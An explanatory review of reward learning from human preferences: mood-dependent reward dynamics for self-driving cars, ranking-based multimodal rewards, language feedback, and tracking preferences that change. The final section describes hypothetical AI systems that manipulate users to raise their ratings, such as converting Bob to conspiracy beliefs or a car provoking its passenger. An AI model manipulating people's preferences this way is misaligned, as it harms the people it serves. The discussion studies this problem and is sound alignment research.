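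In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues used people's reasons to stop robots from misreading their preferences. Suppose people always prefer a robot to pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. The robot can't tell whether they care about size or colour, just as Basu's car couldn't tell speed from distance in the earlier example. If they add "because it picks up the large box", the robot can tell that size matters. The system uses a language model to represent the reason as a direction in a mathematical space, then trains the reward function to account for the choice mainly by how the trajectories differ in that direction. This made its predictions up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of other methods when such features no longer occurred together.

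People can also give reasons without making a comparison. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed people one trajectory and asked how to improve it. When a person gave an answer such as "move farther from the stove", the robot learned that they would prefer a trajectory with that change. It also learned that this change probably mattered more to them than others they could have asked for, which is similar to what Basu's car learns from a feature answer.

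Ten people tried this with a real robot arm in a model kitchen. They rated the language method 23.9% higher on average than comparisons. They also took 11.3% less time per answer with it, even though they had to type, partly because they watched only one trajectory. However, eight of them found comparisons convenient, while only six found language convenient. The comparison method also chose its pairs at random, so the study doesn't show that language beats well-chosen comparisons.

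The language method also needs hand-made features. Hirota and colleagues used them to create the training data that taught the robot what phrases like "move farther" mean. They left vaguer requests, such as "Be careful around that stove", to future work.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, reverse the order of Basu's two steps. Their robot uses earlier demonstrations to work out which features the person taught poorly, then tells the person to focus on those features before each comparison. Targeting the questions improved learning by up to 30.8% in simulation when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each helped, and they worked better together.

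Considering one feature at a time makes each question easier, but it limits what the robot can learn from the answer. Someone who considers only the distance to other cars can tell the robot that they want more distance, but not how much speed they would give up for it.

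## Can a robot learn preferences that change with events?

A car that asks good questions can still misjudge what a passenger wants if the passenger's mood changes during the ride. In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (2019), Basu, Erdem Bıyık, Zhixun He, Mukesh Singhal and Dorsa Sadigh tried to have a car learn what a passenger wants in each mood and which events change the mood. The method partly worked in simulation. In a study with 10 people, it produced driving they liked but found almost no difference between their moods.

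Basu describes the method in full in the dissertation, starting with an example in which another driver wants to merge. The passenger is happy to slow down and let the driver in, but the driver cuts in close and then crawls, so the passenger gets annoyed and wants to overtake. If the robot assumes a single fixed reward function, it may treat the second choice as noise.

A fixed reward function could explain this example. Someone who values speed might let a car in because it delays them by a second, then overtake because staying behind would delay them by minutes. In Basu's clearer example, another car tries to merge and the passenger now wants to speed up and block it. The situation is the same but the passenger makes the opposite choice, so a reward function that scores only the next few seconds can't explain both choices.

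### How the model represents moods

Basu calls each mood a mode and gives each one its own weights. A passenger in mode m scores a trajectory as w_m·φ and compares trajectories using the usual noisy-rationality formula. Basu assumes the mode stays the same within each short driving clip but can change between clips.

A second set of weights, γ (gamma), predicts these changes. Each mode has a mode-utility function, which scores the clip the passenger has just experienced:

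U_m = γ_m·φ(last clip)

The higher the score, the more likely the passenger is to switch to that mode. Basu imagines a calm driver who gets cut off and thinks that an aggressive driver would have prevented it by keeping a shorter gap. That thought may make the calm driver aggressive, but some people stay calm, so the model predicts only the probability of a switch.

The designer also provides a matrix G, which sets how likely each switch is before considering the last clip. With defensive, neutral and aggressive modes, for example, the designer could rule out a jump straight from defensive to aggressive. The full rule is:

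P(next mode is m′, given current mode m) = G_mm′ exp(U_m′) / Σₖ G_mk exp(U_k)

The reward functions and the switching rule together make up the passenger's reward dynamics.

In the experiments, Basu used two modes and treated every switch as equally likely in advance. G then cancels out of the formula, so the current mode doesn't affect the next one. In this simplified model, a passenger who has been furious for ten minutes is as likely to be calm after the next clip as one who was calm all along. The model can represent a reaction to the last event but not a lasting mood.

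The features may also leave out what causes the annoyance. Basu used only five of the driving model's seven features, and only one of those five, distance to other cars, depends directly on the other driver. A clip in which another driver cuts in could have much the same feature values as one in which the passenger's own car drives up close behind that driver.

### How the linked questions work

The car learns the reward dynamics from hierarchical queries, each of which is a chain of comparisons. The passenger first watches an opening clip meant to set their mood, then chooses between two continuations of it, and then between two continuations of the one they chose.

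If c is the opening clip and a₁ and a₂ are the two chosen trajectories, the probability of the answers with two modes is:

P(a₁, a₂) = Σ P(m₁ | c) P(a₁ | m₁) P(m₂ | a₁) P(a₂ | m₂)

The sum covers the four possible combinations of modes m₁ and m₂ during the two comparisons. For each combination, the car multiplies the probability of the passenger being in those modes by the probability of their giving those answers. The probability of each answer comes from the formula for noisy rationality, using that mode's weights. The probability of each mode comes from the switching rule, which simplifies to:

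P(m | clip) = exp(γ_m·φ(clip)) / [exp(γ₁·φ(clip)) + exp(γ₂·φ(clip))]

Suppose after a certain opening clip the passenger has a 75% chance of being competitive and a 25% chance of being cooperative. They choose trajectory A 80% of the time when competitive and 20% when cooperative. Overall, they choose it 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time. A car with a fixed reward function would model the passenger as slightly preferring A and often choosing inconsistently, though they have a clear preference in each mood.

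The car can use the opening clip to discover this. If a more pleasant clip reduces the chance of the competitive mode to 25%, the passenger will choose A only 35% of the time. A fixed reward function predicts the same percentage after both clips if the two options have the same features each time.

### Why ordinary comparisons can't separate moods

Without such clips, even an unlimited number of comparisons may not be enough. Suppose a passenger spends half their time in each of two exactly opposite moods. If they choose A over B 90% of the time in one mood, they choose it 10% of the time in the other, which averages 50%. The same happens with every pair, so their choices look random. As Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, earlier theoretical work implies that pairwise comparisons can't always identify the separate reward functions in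 a mixture.

Basu's method tries to avoid this by modelling how the probability of each mode depends on the last clip. With the simplified switching rule, the second comparison works just like a new question that opens with the trajectory the passenger just chose. The benefit therefore comes from knowing what the passenger saw beforehand, which the chain conveniently provides. Basu acknowledges that the method is not guaranteed to identify more than two modes.

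Another problem is label switching. The names "mode 1" and "mode 2" are arbitrary, so swapping both the reward weights and the switching weights doesn't change the answers the car predicts. Suppose the true weights for speed are 0.9 in one mode and 0.1 in the other. A car that considers both labellings equally likely will estimate 0.5 for each mode, which is wrong for both.

To prevent this, Basu required the first switching weight to be larger for mode 1 than for mode 2. This fixes the labels unless the two weights are nearly equal, in which case a small error in the estimate can still reverse their order and swap the modes. Basu reports that the constraint didn't fully solve the problem and that the switching rule was slow to learn.

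### What the simulations found

In the dissertation's main simulation, the car used volume removal, the same rule as in the 2018 study, to choose which 600 of 10,000 randomly generated hierarchical queries to ask. The simulated passengers always chose the trajectory their current reward function favoured and always switched to the more likely mode. Basu compared the results with those from randomly chosen queries, averaging over five sets of true values.

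The measure was alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weight vectors. Alignment is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

| What the car learned | Alignment with chosen queries | Alignment with random queries |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function for mode 1 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Reward function for mode 2 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Switching rule | 0.60 | 0.63 |

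Choosing the queries helped with only one of the three. Even after 1,200 answers from passengers who never made mistakes, the car's estimate of what changed their mood was still rough, with an alignment of 0.60, or an angle of about 53 degrees.

The car also learned from simulated passengers who made mistakes, though Basu ran that test for up to 2,000 queries. It learned a mode's reward function faster when the passenger was in that mode more often. This could be a problem in practice, because a car might have few chances to learn what a seldom-angry passenger wants when they are angry.

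### What the user study found

Basu first used 50 hierarchical queries to learn general reward dynamics that favoured legal driving, then adjusted them for each of the 10 participants using that person's answers. In a later test, participants watched an opening clip and rated five continuations on a seven-point scale for how much they would like to ride in the car. Two continuations were the best according to the participant's two learned reward functions, two came from altered versions of those functions, and one came from random weights.

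Participants rated the learned trajectories significantly higher than the others, and the random ones lowest. But the two learned reward functions were nearly the same for each person. Their average rewards differed by 6% to 12%, and the ratings didn't depend significantly on the participant's supposed mood.

Even that small difference may not reflect a change in preference, because multiplying every weight by 1.1 raises the average reward by 10% without changing which trajectory scores highest. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, notes that the weights in the two modes pointed in broadly the same direction and differed somewhat in size.

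The comparison with altered weights was also an easy test. Basu altered the weights by adding random noise with a standard deviation of half the length of the weight vector. If each of the five weights received noise of this size, the total change would typically be about as large as the original vector, although Basu limited changes to the weights for staying on the road and avoiding collisions. The learned trajectories could beat those from the altered weights simply because the learned weights were sensible.

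The study didn't compare reward dynamics with a single reward function learned from the same people, so it doesn't show that reward dynamics fit people better. It also didn't test the general weights that everyone started from, so the high ratings may reflect what most people like rather than what the car learned about each person.

According to the paper's abstract, reward dynamics "can match human preferences accurately". The study supports this only in that people liked the driving. Bıyık calls the results inconclusive on whether people change their preferences in response to other drivers.

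Basu gives two reasons for the shortfall. The reward functions that produce legal driving are a very small part of the space of possible ones, so the car used most of its questions to find that part and would have needed many more to tell moods apart within it. Basu also says the study failed to capture the emotions that make people change their preferences, and calls for more realistic simulators. Bıyık likewise suspects the simulation didn't make people angry or frustrated.

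If people did change their preferences, the car needs to ask more or better questions, but if they stayed calm, no number of questions would have revealed a second mood. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by asking participants after each opening clip how annoyed they felt. They should also check whether the situation alone explains the change, since in the 2017 study the gap between people's own driving and the driving they preferred varied by task.

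### Learning separate preferences from rankings

Myers and colleagues, including Bıyık and Sadigh, approached mixed preferences differently, by asking people to rank several trajectories from best to worst. Rankings can reveal opposite moods that can't be seen in comparisons. Someone whose order is A, B, C in one mood and C, B, A in the other will usually put B in the middle, while someone choosing at random will do so a third of the time.

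The team showed that rankings of K trajectories are generally enough to identify M reward functions if:

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark means factorial. Rankings of six items are enough for two reward functions, and rankings of eight items are enough for six. The result assumes that people follow the ranking model and that the robot can ask as many questions as it needs.

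In simulation, a robot that assumed two reward functions improved over the course of 15 rankings from pairs of people with different preferences, while a robot that assumed only one did not. On a simulated moon-landing task, choosing questions for information gain performed better than choosing them at random, and volume removal performed worse than random. This suggests that Basu's method, which used volume removal, might also have learned more with a different rule for choosing questions. Bıyık's dissertation suggests the same change.

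Myers and colleagues then tested rankings with people. In the moon-landing task, 24 participants received one of two instructions at random for each question: land softly or stay in the air as long as possible. The robot wasn't told which instruction they had. Choosing questions by information gain let it learn as much from 9 or 10 rankings as it did from 15 random ones. Another 26 people, in pairs, ranked videos of a robot arm putting a banana on a shelf. In that task, the advantage was only about 10%.

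These participants had different goals because of their instructions or because they were different people, so the study doesn't show that one person's preferences change with mood. The method also learns how often each reward function applies but not when, so a car might learn that its passenger is impatient 40% of the time without knowing whether they are impatient now. Basu's switching rule covers when each one applies, but the car learned the rule poorly.

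Response times might help separate moods without requiring rankings. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a standard psychological model in which people gather evidence about two options until they are ready to choose. They tend to answer faster when they value one option much more than the other. The passenger with two opposite moods would choose each trajectory half the time but answer quickly, whereas someone who didn't care would probably take longer. The paper is about combining answers from many people, so applying its method to one person's moods would be an extension.

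### Following gradual changes

Other recent work tracks preferences as they change but does not predict the events that change them. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that summarises product reviews according to what a user cares about. In a simulation, the user's interest shifted gradually from one aspect of the products to another, and the system's estimate lagged because it received feedback only after each interaction. It recovered better when it selected material partly at random, which kept it from showing only what the user had previously liked.

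*PEARL* (2026) found a similar benefit from exploration. In one experiment, 75% of simulated users changed their preferences over the first three rounds of training and then kept the new ones. Every method's performance fell sharply during the change, but by round 10 the method that had explored during that period was 3.6 points ahead of one that always chose what currently looked best.

By the time a car has learned from a passenger's answers that they are angry, the passenger may have calmed down. Such a delay matters less for tastes that change over months than for anger that lasts a minute. *MEMOIR* (2026), which measures changing preferences in Amazon reviews, uses a model that assumes preferences keep moving in a consistent direction. The paper offers the untested hypothesis that this assumption may not suit people whose preferences go back and forth.

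### Which preference should the car serve?

A car that could recognise a passenger's every mood would still need to know which mood's preferences to follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Similarly, a calm passenger might tell a car never to drive aggressively, then demand that it overtake when another driver annoys them.

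The choice is harder when the system itself can change what people want. In another example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially rates seeing them at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

The same incentive could arise with Basu's model, because the car's driving affects the passenger's next mood. Suppose a car can score 1 point a minute with a calm passenger and 3 with a competitive one, but loses 10 points for provoking the passenger. On a 30-minute trip, it would score 30 by keeping the passenger calm and 80 by provoking them at the start and keeping them competitive. Basu's experiments only involved learning the reward dynamics, and no car planned a trip this way.

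The car would also have no good evidence for comparing those scores. The passenger's answers show which trajectory they prefer within a mood, but not whether they are happier in one mood than another. Adding 10 points to the score of every trajectory in the competitive mood wouldn't change the answers, but it could make provoking the passenger look worthwhile.

Carroll and colleagues examined eight possible rules for which preferences a system should serve and found problems with all of them.

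| Preferences the system serves | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | The system may make the person easier to please |
| Their final preferences | It may use any means to win their approval at the end |
| Their initial preferences | It may stop them changing their mind or leave their later self unhappy |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | It gives up on helping them develop better ones, and may still influence them |
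| Their preferences at each moment, with no influence on how these change | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their immediate preferences, ignoring the future | It may still influence them, as clickbait does, and it can't plan |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| All the preferences they could have, acting only if none of them would favour inaction | It may again have to do nothing |

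Serving people's initial preferences can leave them unhappy, even though it may look safest because the system gains nothing by changing what they want. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preference will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

The formulas don't determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's example could also fit a change most people would welcome. An educational assistant or a therapy chatbot, for instance, is supposed to influence its users. The team doubts there is a single correct rule but thinks AI systems may be able to make acceptable trade-offs, as people do when they help someone whose wishes change.

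For a car, one such trade-off would be to adapt to the passenger's current mood within limits they set while calm. The passenger might allow the car to overtake more readily when they are impatient, but never to follow another car closely. The car would still have to decide what to do if the impatient passenger tried to remove the limits.
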